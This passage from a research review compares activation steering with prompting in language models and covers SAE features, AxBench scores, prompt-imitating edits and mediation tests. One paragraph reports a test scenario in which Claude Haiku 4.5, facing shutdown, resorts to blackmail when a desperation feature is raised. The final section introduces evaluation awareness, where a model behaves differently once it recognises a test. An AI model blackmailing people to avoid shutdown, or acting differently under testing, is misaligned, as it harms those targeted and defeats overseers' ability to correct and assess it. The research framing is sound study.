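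Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that checking a feature's output made little difference. Features chosen only for when they were active also mostly steered the model towards the matching topic. This is more encouraging than the evidence that labels describe when a feature is active but not what it does. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches for popular topics, so their result shows only that an SAE contains some features that steer well. It may not contain one for the concept a researcher wants. They also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different set of SAEs.

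Preliminary work at Anthropic shows that a feature's activity can be a misleading guide to whether editing it will change the model's answer. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) studied features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features can write to several later layers. Two of these features were active on the word "green", and both made words for green more likely. When the researchers asked for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other changed nothing.

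Both features had a causal effect, but on different questions, because they feed into different later features. The feature that changed the original answer connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying the word "green". The other connected mostly to features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes that web designers use. When Goel and colleagues asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

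To test whether such connections help in general, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and the researchers scored the position of the correct feature from 0 (first place) to 1 (last). Random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average position |
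|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Passages and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Passages and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The passages alone, the usual basis for a label, were hardly better than guessing. Adding the later features helped, but the correct feature still often ranked far from first.

Jørgensen and Hansen steered successfully with features they had picked by activity. Their result probably differs from that of Goel and colleagues because the two studies chose different cases. Jørgensen and Hansen only needed a feature that would bring up a broad topic when turned up strongly, whereas Goel and colleagues deliberately chose features that were hard to tell apart and asked which one controlled a particular answer. Activity seems to be an adequate guide for the first purpose but a poor one for the second.

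Goel and colleagues also examined several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In their test scenario, the model learns that it will be shut down and has the opportunity to blackmail the person responsible. One of the features connected to later features for acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Raising that one feature made the model resort to blackmail, and raising any of the others had no effect.

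### Strength against coherence

A stronger edit brings in more of the concept but damages the text. Wu and colleagues found that relevance fell steadily as they increased the strength, for every kind of vector they tested. The concept rating rose and then fell in the earlier layers, but mostly kept rising in the later ones.

In the Eiffel Tower model, the narrow range of useful strengths also shifted from question to question. Asked "Who are you?", Llama described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive nonsense at 11. Asked how to start a business, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

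The model's builders then tried a range of strengths on 50 instructions and scored the answers on the three AxBench ratings, using a different judge. Weak edits did not change the answers. Very strong ones produced strings of the letter E, and the concept rating fell again because the text no longer mentioned the tower. The best strength was about half the length of a typical activation at that layer. Even at that strength, the average ratings were only about 0.75 for concept, 1.5 for relevance and 1.0 for fluency.

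A larger test with 400 instructions compared this edit with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that told Llama to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response. The prompt scored 1.67 and the edit 0.44. Each answer's score is the harmonic mean of its ratings for concept, relevance and fluency, so a single zero rating makes the whole score zero. The edit's average ratings were 1.03 for concept, 1.35 for relevance and 0.78 for fluency, and the harmonic mean of those averages is 1.0. Its average score was lower because more than half of its answers had at least one zero. The edit failed outright on many instructions and worked on others.

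Clamping the feature instead of adding its direction increased the concept rating without lowering the other two. The builders suspect that other features offset an added vector and that clamping corrects for this, but they have not tested it. Less random sampling and a penalty for repeated words improved fluency. Wu and colleagues left such penalties out of AxBench, reasoning that ordinary users don't apply them, which may explain part of the difference between the two results. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers at once was barely better than steering one, perhaps because the features largely duplicate each other. The Eiffel Tower results cover only one concept in one model, and the scores varied a great deal from answer to answer.

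Bhalla and colleagues measured the same trade-off before AxBench appeared. They steered four small models towards ten simple topics, such as chess, coffee and yoga, and checked whether the topic word appeared in the next 30 tokens. Another model rated the text's coherence, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94. The prompts were open-ended, such as a request for a favourite joke, so almost any topic could fit. Even in this easy test, none of the interpretability methods combined success and coherence as well as simply asking the model to talk about the topic. The best of them used directions tied to single words in the model's vocabulary. It got the topic into roughly half of the outputs while keeping coherence near normal, but it can't express a concept that has no obvious word.

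The AxBench score favours strong edits. A good answer that lacks the concept scores 0, while an awkward answer with a 1 on every rating scores 1. Choosing the strength with the highest score therefore tends to select edits that do visible damage. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compares several kinds of steering vector on AxBench, but counts only concepts for which every method on every model reaches a minimum rating for fluency and relevance. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, but scores fell sharply once the minimum exceeded 1.2 out of 2, and the methods with the strongest steering effects lost the most. No concept passed a minimum above 1.7.

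### Training vectors for prompt tokens alone

Most edits change the activations of every token, including those of the answer as the model writes it, so each new word depends on altered activations at every earlier position. Bao and colleagues tested whether this is necessary by adding a vector to only a few tokens of the user's prompt. Adding it to the first two and last two tokens worked best overall.

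Editing the activations of four tokens can influence a whole answer because the model stores information about each prompt token at each layer, and attention uses this information every time the model generates a new token. The edit changes what the model stores for those four tokens in the later layers. From then on the model runs normally, much as it does after processing an instruction.

Bao and colleagues also changed how researchers obtain the vector. In earlier work, training adjusted only the direction v, and researchers found the strength α afterwards by trying many values for each concept. Bao and colleagues trained both together. The edit adds the product αv, and one training step changes this product by

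change in αv = Δα·v + α·Δv + Δα·Δv

where Δα and Δv are the changes in the strength and the direction. If one of these terms is much larger than the others, training effectively adjusts only the strength or only the direction. If the product grows too large, it overwhelms the activation.

Bao and colleagues found how to keep all three terms at a stable size in models of any width. Let n be the number of coordinates in an activation. The coordinates of v start at a size of about 1/√n, which gives v a length of about one. α then has to be on the order of √n so that the size of each coordinate of αv doesn't depend on n. Training likewise uses larger steps for α and proportionally smaller ones for v. For n = 2,500, the coordinates of v start at around 0.02, and α starts at some modest multiple of 50. Researchers still have to find the right multiple, but only once per layer rather than once per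 concept.

A vector's score depends heavily on how training handles its strength. In AxBench, a vector trained with its strength fixed at 1 had scored 0.024 on Gemma-2-9B. The same kind of vector scored 0.788 when the strength was varied during training and tuned afterwards, and 0.821 when the strength was learned along with the direction.

The highest scores came from a training goal that makes the model prefer a response with the concept to an ordinary one:

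| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Trained vector on all tokens | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Trained vector on four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

The four-token vector beat prompting on two of the three models, although its margin on Qwen was small and that test covered only 100 concepts. Edits trained to imitate the effect of a prompt, as in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), have also beaten prompting on AxBench.

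In a smaller test on Qwen with ten concepts, editing activations at more tokens brought in more of the concept but made the answers worse. Editing the whole prompt gave the highest concept rating, 1.58, but an overall score of only 0.88. Editing four tokens gave a concept rating of 1.33 and an overall score of 1.16.

These vectors, the edits that compete with prompting, are closer to a very small fine-tuning of the model than to a discovery of something already inside it. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training responses from the label, so a trained vector depends on the label's wording, as a steering prompt does. Bao and colleagues found that the best directions for prompt tokens differ from those for the whole text, so a researcher cannot simply apply a difference of means to four prompt tokens.

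AxBench scores also say little about whether a steered model can still do its job. Bao and colleagues therefore gave steered models a set of school-level maths problems, averaging the results over 50 concepts. These are the percentages of correct answers, with vectors trained simply to make the concept responses more likely:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
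| Steering prompt | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Trained vector on all tokens | 10.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Trained vector on four prompt tokens | 50.5 | 68.4 | 78.2 |

Editing every token almost eliminated the ability to solve the maths problems, even though the same kind of vector did fairly well on AxBench. One bad step is enough to spoil a maths answer, while an answer to an everyday question can still be good despite some odd wording. Editing four tokens preserved most of the ability but reduced it much more than a prompt did. The prompt also lowered accuracy, especially in the smallest model, which lost 18 percentage points when it had to work an unrelated concept into its solutions. The differences were smaller on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where Gemma-2-9B fell from 74 percent to 62 with a prompt, 55 with the four-token vector and 54 with the vector on all tokens.

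The maths prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, compared with fewer than 25 on average in the ten-concept test. On the two Gemma models, the four-token vector now introduced its concept less successfully than the all-token vector, scoring 0.49 overall against 0.64 on Gemma-2-9B. On Qwen it still did better, scoring 1.04 against 0.75. The steering prompts scored higher than either vector on all three models, including 1.33 on Gemma-2-9B and 1.47 on Qwen.

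## What does an instruction change inside the model?

A steering prompt alters the activations of the tokens that come after it, so researchers can describe its effect in the same terms as an activation edit. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte do this by subtraction. They let a model answer a question with a steering prompt in place. Then they run the model on the same question and the same answer without the steering prompt, and compare the activations at each layer for each token of the answer:

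prompt-induced change = activation with the prompt − activation without it

The answer has to be the same in both runs. If the model wrote a new answer without the prompt, the difference between the runs would also reflect the different words.

The change a steering prompt makes is defined as the prompted activations minus the unprompted ones, so adding it to the unprompted activations gives the prompted ones exactly, however complicated the change is. The change depends on the steering prompt, the question and every earlier word of the answer, and a simple edit, such as adding one fixed vector, may or may not be able to replace it.

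Heyman and Vandeputte distinguish two forms of this change. The accumulated change at a layer is the difference between complete runs with and without the steering prompt, so it includes everything the prompt has contributed up to that layer. The local change is what a single layer takes from the prompt. To measure it, they feed the layer the prompted activations from the layer below, but replace the activations of the steering prompt's tokens with ones from an unsteered run. The local change is the difference this replacement makes to the layer's output.

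### How prompt tokens affect the answer

Attention, which carries information from the prompt to the answer, consists of several heads working in parallel. For the token it is processing, a head gives each available token a weight and averages their value vectors:

o = (a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …) / (a₁ + a₂ + …)

Here a₁ is the weight of the first token and u₁ is that token's value, a vector the head computes from the token's activation. The weight is large when the current token's query vector matches the earlier token's key vector.

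Suppose a steering prompt adds one more token, with weight a and value u. If A is the sum of the other weights, the head's output changes by

a / (A + a) × (u − o)

With A = 1 and a = 3, the output moves three quarters of the way towards the prompt token's value. With a = 0.05, it moves about 5 percent. The same prompt token can therefore change one answer token a lot and the next very little, depending on their queries.

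In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked when editing an existing token could produce the same output as adding a prompt token. Together, the two tokens would contribute a₁u₁ + au, where a₁ and a are their weights and u₁ and u are their values. To match this, the edit must change the existing token's weight to a₁ + a and its value to (a₁u₁ + au) / (a₁ + a). Zhu and Zhu prove that adding a single vector to the token's activation can do this, provided some direction changes the token's weight without changing its value.

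The match is exact for one head and one query. Other answer tokens have other queries, and the same edit still matches only if those queries differ from the first in directions that don't affect how they interact with the relevant keys. For queries outside this set, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from it. Longer prompts and edits to more tokens add more constraints. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model, the measured errors followed this pattern. Zhu and Zhu do not claim that a set of such edits could replace a prompt throughout a whole model.

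A related result treats the prompt as a temporary change to the model's weights. Let W be the first weight matrix of an MLP, x its input without the prompt, and δ what the prompt adds to that input through attention. Then

W(x + δ) = (W + ΔW)x, where ΔW = (Wδ)xᵀ / ‖x‖²

so changing the weights by ΔW has the same effect as the prompt. Dherin and colleagues showed in *Learning without training* (2025) that the full effect on a transformer block consists of a weight update of this kind plus an added vector, which resembles a steering vector. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the proof to the design that Gemma models use. Since ΔW depends on x, each token needs its own update. These proofs guarantee that an equivalent edit exists, but the edit may be as complicated as the prompt's effect.

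### Two conditions for a constant steering vector

Heyman and Vandeputte state two assumptions under which the accumulated change would reduce to an ordinary steering vector. Under the first, the change lies along one direction v at every token, and only its size c varies:

change at token i = cᵢv

Under the second condition, the change is the same size at every token. If both conditions hold, every cᵢ equals some constant α, and the prompt changes the activations exactly as the edit h′ = h + αv does.

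Suppose a prompt changes one token's activation by (0.6, 0.8) and the next token's by (0.06, 0.08). Both changes lie along the same direction, so the first assumption holds, but their lengths are 1 and 0.1, so the second fails. Adding a constant vector with the average length of 0.55 would change the first token's activation about half as much as the prompt does, and the second's more than five times as much.

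Real prompts behave like this example. When Heyman and Vandeputte prompted Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic, the prompt changed the activations at layer 16 much more at some tokens than at others, and they saw the same in other models and for other traits. The change was large at sentence markers and at branching points, where the answer could still become sycophantic or not. In one example, a user complains that traditional holidays have become too commercial, and the prompted model replies that it "wholeheartedly" shares the sentiment. The instruction presumably matters most while the model could still object, and much less for the tokens that complete the word "wholeheartedly".

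Clamping does not solve this problem, because it brings every token to the same level, whereas a prompt leaves some tokens almost unchanged.

The local change also varies across layers. Layers where the prompt affects many tokens alternate with layers where it contributes almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question. Heyman and Vandeputte made single-layer edits for three traits in three models. For two of the models, they used the layers that earlier researchers had found most effective, and for the third, Llama-3.2-3B, they chose layer 16 themselves. In eight of the nine combinations of trait and model, the edited layer was the last one with a large local change or the one right after it. By that depth, the accumulated change has begun to level off, so an edit there can substitute for most of what the prompt has contributed.

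### Edits trained to imitate a prompt

If the size of the change varies from token to token, an edit that imitates a prompt needs a way to predict it. Heyman and Vandeputte propose that the token's own unprompted activation contains enough information. This is plausible because that activation determines the query, and the query determines how much each head takes from the prompt. Their prompt steering replacement (PSR) models use the edit

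h′ = h + α·λ(h)·v, where λ(h) = max(0, h·w + b)

The vector v is the direction of the edit, as before. A second vector w and a number b determine the coefficient λ for each token. With b = −0.5, a token with h·w = 0.3 gets a coefficient of 0 and stays unchanged, while one with h·w = 1.7 gets 1.2. The researcher still sets the overall strength α.

A single-layer PSR model can fully match the prompt's effect only if later layers use no further information from the prompt. An all-layer model has a separate v, w and b for each layer. It imitates the prompt's local change at each layer in turn, working on activations that earlier edits have already altered.

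Heyman and Vandeputte train these models on answers that the model itself gave to steering prompts. They try two training goals. The first minimises the squared difference between the edited and the prompted activations, in the edited layer and all later ones. The second makes the prompted answer as likely as possible, without constraining the activations in between. For personality traits, they keep only answers that a judge model found coherent and that showed the trait. Because the training data leaves out the prompt's failures, the edits could do better than the prompt does on average.

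### Traits, formatting and general concepts

The trait experiments covered evil, sycophancy and hallucination. To compare the methods at equal quality, Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the strength of every edit until its answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. These are the trait scores out of 100 at that point, with all edits except the difference of means trained to match activations:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
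|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific edit, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific edits, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Token-specific coefficients help considerably when the edit is confined to one layer. Editing all layers helps more, and constant vectors then do about as well as token-specific coefficients. The results also depend on the coherence level chosen. At a coherence of 80 out of 100, which is lower than the prompts' coherence, the single-layer token-specific edit reaches 91.1 on the smaller Llama and 98.8 on the larger one.

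Formatting instructions are harder to imitate. The next test used 12 types, such as writing in lower case, avoiding commas or answering in JSON, and a script checked whether the model complied. The edits below were trained to make the prompted answers likely, and the numbers are percentages of answers that complied:

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
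| No instruction or edit | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Constant vector, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Token-specific edit, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Token-specific edits, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Instruction plus one-layer token-specific edit | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

Heyman and Vandeputte fixed the strength at 1 here instead of tuning it. This may have limited the effect of the single constant vector, since the model's answers with that vector were about as coherent as those without any edit, which suggests the strength could have been raised.

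The edits fell well short of the prompt on Gemma-2-9B, apparently because one direction per layer is not enough. For several types of instruction, training barely reduced the difference between the edited and prompted activations. Training on the answers alone worked better in most settings, probably because the edit can then produce the same output in some other way. Five of the 12 types also take an argument, such as the number of sections to include, and a single vector can't specify the number. Without these five types, the all-layer edits beat the prompt on three of the four models, but on Gemma-2-9B they reached only 78.1 percent, compared with 85.4 percent for the prompt.

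Combining the prompt with the activation edit worked better than either alone. The combination beat the prompt alone by 7 to 24 percentage points, although the edit was derived from answers to the same kind of instruction. It also reduced coherence by 6 points on Mistral-7B and by almost nothing on Gemma-2-9B.

On AxBench, where answers score from 0 to 2, all-layer PSR models trained to match activations scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. The edits brought in more of the concept but made answers less relevant. On the smaller model, the concept rating rose from 0.72 to 1.06 while relevance fell from 1.76 to 1.43. In a single layer of the larger model, token-specific coefficients scored about the same as a constant vector (0.900 versus 0.903). AxBench concepts are often topics that can run through a whole answer, so the choice of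 which tokens to edit may matter less there.

The method covers one instruction at a time. Heyman and Vandeputte acknowledge that it cannot yet replace a full system prompt.

### How close the edited activations come

An edit can produce the same behaviour as a prompt without producing the same activations. To measure the difference, Heyman and Vandeputte compared the change due to each edit with the prompt-induced change on the same answer tokens:

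relative error = ‖change from prompt − change from edit‖ / ‖change from prompt‖

An error of 0 means the edit reproduces the prompted state exactly, and an error of 1 is what you get with no edit. An edit in the right direction but three times the right length has an error of 2, so an effective edit can leave the model further from the prompted state than it was before the edit.

When the researchers edited only layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B for sycophancy, the edits' error jumped above 1 at that layer and fell below 1 in later layers. In two worked examples, a constant vector changed the tokens about equally at layer 16, but by layer 26 the change had begun to vary between tokens much as it does with a prompt. The later layers seem to correct part of the mismatch.

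The all-layer PSR model had the lowest error. From layer 10 onwards, its activations were closer to the prompted activations than those from other prompts asking for sycophancy in different words. This comparison favours the edit, because the PSR model was trained to minimise the same difference, though on other questions. The comparison also shows that equivalent instructions can produce activations that are far apart, so a match in behaviour does not require a close match in activations.

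An edit can closely match the prompted activations without showing how the prompt works at a given layer. The all-layer edits with constant coefficients and those with token-specific coefficients both did so, but their vectors at the same layer pointed in quite different directions. Training adjusts all the vectors together, so one layer can compensate for another. To study a particular layer, Heyman and Vandeputte recommend replacing only that layer's contribution and keeping the prompt in place everywhere else.

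The mismatch can be very large. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They also made a second version of each prompt, with the answers shuffled so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. The difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token is the change that the correct examples produce. A steering vector that made the model do the task despite the shuffled examples was 77 times as long as the typical change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At these lengths, the vectors produced 54 percent (Qwen) and 82 percent (Llama) of the effect of copying the correct prompt's last-token activations into every layer from the edited one onwards. When shortened to the length of the typical change, they produced less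 than 2 percent.

Copying the correct prompt's activation into just one layer also achieved less than 2 percent. Shih and colleagues chose early layers, the seventh and eighth blocks, where most of the prompt's contribution is probably still to come. Later layers continue to process the shuffled examples, and no further activations are corrected. A single early edit therefore has to be far larger than the natural change to have a comparable effect. An edit that large may also not be specific to its task. In Qwen, three vectors of the same length from other sources, including one for a different task, worked at least as well as the intended one, whereas in Llama only the intended vector worked.

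The experiment covers one task and one layer per model, which the researchers had selected because steering worked well there.

### From one prompt to another by geometry

Another way to simplify the effect of a prompt is to look at many inputs at once. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave models the same texts or images with two different questions. One set consisted of 1,920 short stories, and the questions were what topic the story was about and what emotion it expressed. Each question gives a cloud of activations, one for each story, at the last token before the answer. Cheng and Kriegeskorte then looked for a single rule that moves every point of the first cloud to its place in the second. They tried five kinds, each more flexible than the last:

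| Kind of map | What it can do to the cloud |
|---|---|
| Translation | Add the same vector to every activation |
| Rigid map with uniform scaling | Also rotate or reflect the cloud and change its overall size |
| Rigid map with axis scaling | Stretch each axis by its own factor after the rotation |
| Affine map | Mix the coordinates in any linear way, and add a vector |
| Nonlinear map | Apply a small neural network |

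The best translation is the mean of the second cloud minus the mean of the first, and adding this difference of means is ordinary constant steering.

Across three language models, three vision-language models and six text or image datasets, the translation explained the largest share of the change between prompts on inputs not used for fitting, and it dominated in the early layers. The other maps added smaller amounts, mainly in the middle and late layers, with the affine map adding the most among them. The change grew with depth. Its squared size was at most about 1 percent of the activations' squared size in early layers and 10 to 100 percent near the output.

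However, the translation could not reproduce the arrangement of the cloud. When the question is about emotion, stories with the same emotion move closer together in the later layers. Adding one vector to every activation shifts the whole cloud and leaves all distances within it unchanged, so it cannot create such groups. Rotation and uniform scaling cannot either, because they preserve the relative distances between stories. Scaling the axes separately helped somewhat. The affine map was the first to come close to the arrangement under the second prompt, and the nonlinear map improved on it only slightly.

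To test the effect on behaviour, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran the model on the first question, replaced the last token's activation at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model answer. Translation alone moved many answers towards the second question, and each more flexible map moved them closer.

In one of their examples with LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model, the first question was "What is the capital of France?" and the second asked how many people were in an image. After translation by a constant vector, the model stopped answering "Paris" and answered "two" for nearly every image, including at least one with nobody in it. With rotation and scaling added, most of the answers matched those the model gave when the researchers inserted the real activation from the counting question. In another example, the first question asked whether there were any people in the image. Translation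 alone then produced mostly correct counts for images with people, but the model still answered "no" instead of zero for images without any. This suggests that a constant vector can change the kind of answer the model gives, but the activation must already contain the information needed for a correct answer in a usable form.

Inserting a single activation worked here but failed for Shih and colleagues, probably because the insertions were made at different depths. The LLaVA examples used layer 22 of 28, by which point the prompt has already had most of its effect.

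The success of translation is also compatible with the evidence that constant vectors imitate prompts badly, because the two studies make different comparisons. Cheng and Kriegeskorte compare many inputs at one token, just before the answer, while Heyman and Vandeputte follow the change from token to token within the answer. A prompt can shift the activations at the last input token by a similar vector for every story and still affect some words of each answer much more than others.

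If so, a constant vector should do less harm when researchers add it only at that token. Zhu and Zhu tested this with differences of means on four models and five tasks. Editing only the last prompt token, or that token and the next four, often gave much of the control that editing every token did, and reduced the model's accuracy on other questions less. Prompts did well at controlling sentiment and politeness, but edits were better than prompts at making models refuse harmful requests and write the final answer to a maths problem in plain text. Models tend to put such answers in a typeset box, and the instruction alone often failed to stop this. The edit affected the format of the final answer even after a long stretch of reasoning, although the editing had stopped within the first few tokens.

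Cheng and Kriegeskorte's maps also worked for reworded questions. In Llama 3 8B, a map fitted to one wording of the emotion question predicted the activations for a second wording almost as well as a map fitted to the second wording, except in the earliest layers. But in the later layers, the translation fitted to the emotional stories explained much less of the change on passages in various writing styles, so a vector fitted to one kind of text may need refitting for another.

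The study covers only short questions without worked examples, and it intervenes at one token in one layer at a time.

### A shared origin

Many steering vectors capture the effects of prompts. Researchers often compute a difference-of-means vector from texts the model wrote when instructed to show a trait and when instructed to avoid it. They train other vectors on a prompted model's responses.

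Ye and colleagues made this connection explicit with a method they call tail subtraction. For the concept "dog", the full prompt contains an instruction to answer with a sentence about dogs, three example answers, a final question and the start of a reply, "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". They record the activation at the last token, then subtract the activation at that token when the prompt contains only the final question and the unfinished reply. The difference is the accumulated change that the instruction and examples cause at that token. Averaging this difference over many prompts gives the steering vector.

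The subtraction matters because most of the activation has nothing to do with dogs. In Gemma-2-9B, the activations with and without the instruction had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction. These are the percentages of answers that showed the target behaviour and remained readable, at the best layer and strength that Ye and colleagues found:

| How the vector is computed | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
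|---|---|---|---|
| Average of prompted activations | 28.8 | 16.8 | 40.6 |
| Minus activations from contrasting prompts | 60.1 | 34.8 | 58.4 |
| Minus activations without the instruction and examples | 86.3 | 54.6 | 72.5 |

The vector that most cleanly isolated the effect of a prompt therefore steered best. Vectors from texts that include both a request and its answer depend on the same component. When Ye and colleagues stripped these vectors of the main direction found just before the answer begins, success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points.

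Most steering vectors are made by averaging the effects of similar prompts on activations, so if a prompt and an edit produce similar behaviour, that is only weak evidence that the prompt works through a mechanism researchers had found independently. SAE features are the main exception, because SAE training uses a broad collection of activations and needs no steering prompts.

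## Does a prompt act through the mechanism it was meant to target?

To act through the mechanism that an interpretability finding identified, a prompt has to change the model's activation along the concept direction, and that change has to cause the change in behaviour. Researchers can test the cause by keeping the prompt but holding the activation along that direction at its unprompted value. Most of the prompt's effect should then disappear if it works through the direction. In the Eiffel Tower example, feature 21576 should become more active when Llama follows the instruction to mention the tower, and Llama should mostly stop mentioning the tower when researchers hold the feature at its usual level.

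Several studies show that prompts shift activations along the relevant directions, but nobody appears to have published the full test for a steering prompt written from an SAE label or an NLA explanation. The closest experiments replace a whole activation or switch off attention heads, which are much larger targets than a single concept direction.

### How a mediation test works

A mediation test measures how much of a prompt's effect passes through one internal component. The following numbers are invented. A model flatters the user in 10 percent of its answers without a steering prompt and in 80 percent with one. When researchers keep the prompt but hold the sycophancy direction at its unprompted value, the model flatters the user in 25 percent of its answers. Then

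total effect of the prompt = 80 − 10 = 70 points

effect through the direction = 80 − 25 = 55 points

and about 79 percent of the effect passes through the direction. The other 15 points reach the answers by some other path.

To hold the direction, researchers can fix the component along v separately for each token of the answer:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + (cᵢ − hᵢ·v)v

Here cᵢ is the component along v for token i when the model processes the same answer without the steering prompt. It is measured separately for each token because prompts change some tokens far more than others, as *Steer Like the LLM* showed. Setting it to zero would be wrong, since this model is sometimes sycophantic even without the prompt. The tokens of the steering prompt itself have no unprompted counterpart, so researchers have to leave them unchanged or compare them with a neutral prompt of the same length.

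Researchers often have to hold the direction at later layers as well as the first one they choose, because later layers can attend to the steering prompt again and restore the direction.

The test can also run in reverse, with the prompt left out and the component set to its prompted value. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) defines the two versions as "noising", which holds a component at its baseline value, and "denoising", which inserts the changed value into a baseline run. Noising shows whether the prompt's effect depends on the component, and denoising shows whether the component is enough to produce the effect without the prompt.

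### Backup paths and correlated directions

The two versions can give opposite answers when components interact. Suppose a prompt switches on two components, A and B, and raises flattery by 70 points. These are the results of testing A alone, again with invented numbers:

| How A and B combine | Loss when A is held at its unprompted value | Gain when A's prompted value is inserted without the prompt |
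|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 points | 70 points |
| Both are necessary | 70 points | 0 points |

If either component alone can produce the effect, A looks irrelevant when researchers hold it fixed, because B still produces the effect. If both are necessary, holding either one fixed removes the whole effect, so their shares add up to 200 percent. A share of 79 percent for one component therefore doesn't mean that everything else accounts for exactly 21 percent.

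Correlated directions cause a different error. Suppose the sycophancy direction v has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction u for general enthusiasm, and only u affects how often the model flatters the user. A prompt that adds 5u also raises the component along v by 5 × 0.6 = 3. Holding the component along v at its unprompted value subtracts 3v, which lowers the added component along u from 5 to 5 − 3 × 0.6 = 3.2. The model then flatters the user less, which makes v look responsible for an effect of u.

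An edit can also remove a behaviour just by disturbing the model. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) examined internal changes, called lesions, that make a model's language resemble a type of aphasia. Removing the direction for the matching type undid 53 of 54 lesions, but removing a random direction worked almost as often. Still, removing the matching direction left less of the impairment, with an average probability of 0.010 compared with 0.081 for random directions. A mediation test therefore needs random directions for comparison and a measure finer than whether the behaviour disappeared.

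### Prompts do move the relevant directions

A persona vector is a concept direction for a personality trait, usually computed as a difference of means. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used persona vectors to predict a chatbot's behavior from its system prompt, so that designers could see the prediction before talking to the chatbot. It used Llama-3.2-3B and covered eight traits, including empathy, sycophancy and toxicity.

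To check the vectors, the researchers had Claude Haiku 3.5 write 25 new system prompts for each trait, five at each of five intensity levels. They measured the activation's component along the persona vector at the last token of each prompt. The requested level explained 73 to 90 percent of the variance in this component for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity. It explained 56 to 57 percent for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34 percent for hallucination.

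These correlations are between the direction and the trait level a prompt requests, not the level the chatbot later shows. They are probably somewhat inflated, because Haiku had also written the opposing system prompts behind the vectors, and the researchers chose the layer with the best average fit on the 25 test prompts. Shorter prompts also produced larger components for equivalent content. The researchers did not hold fixed or remove any persona vector while a system prompt was present, so the study doesn't show that the prompts work through these directions.

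An instruction can shift a model's activations along a concept's direction even when the output stays the same. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models to copy out a sentence and, while doing so, either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey then measured the cosine similarity between the activations on the copied sentence and a concept vector for the word. This vector was the model's activations when asked to talk about the word, minus the average for other words.

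When told to think about the word, all the models represented it more strongly than unrelated words, and more strongly than when told not to think about it. The difference usually appeared in the second half of the layers. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as an instruction. The difference was much smaller or absent when the word merely appeared in a positive or negative sentence, such as "I don't often think about aquariums". The models thus seem to respond to the instruction and not just to a nearby "don't".

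The copied sentence is the same in both conditions, so different answer words can't explain the difference in activations. But this also means the direction has no change in behaviour to mediate. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation had faded to its baseline level by the last layer, where it could no longer affect the next word. Lindsey's experiment shows that instructions can move a concept direction, but not that they change answers by moving it.

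Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied a related ability in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*. Models learned from labelled examples in the prompt to raise or lower their activations along a direction the researchers had chosen. Lindsey points out that this could be a by-product of preparing to write words that resemble the examples.

### Evaluation awareness

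Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Safety researchers worry about it because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Researchers can try to reduce it with more realistic prompts or by editing activations, so it is useful for comparing the two methods.

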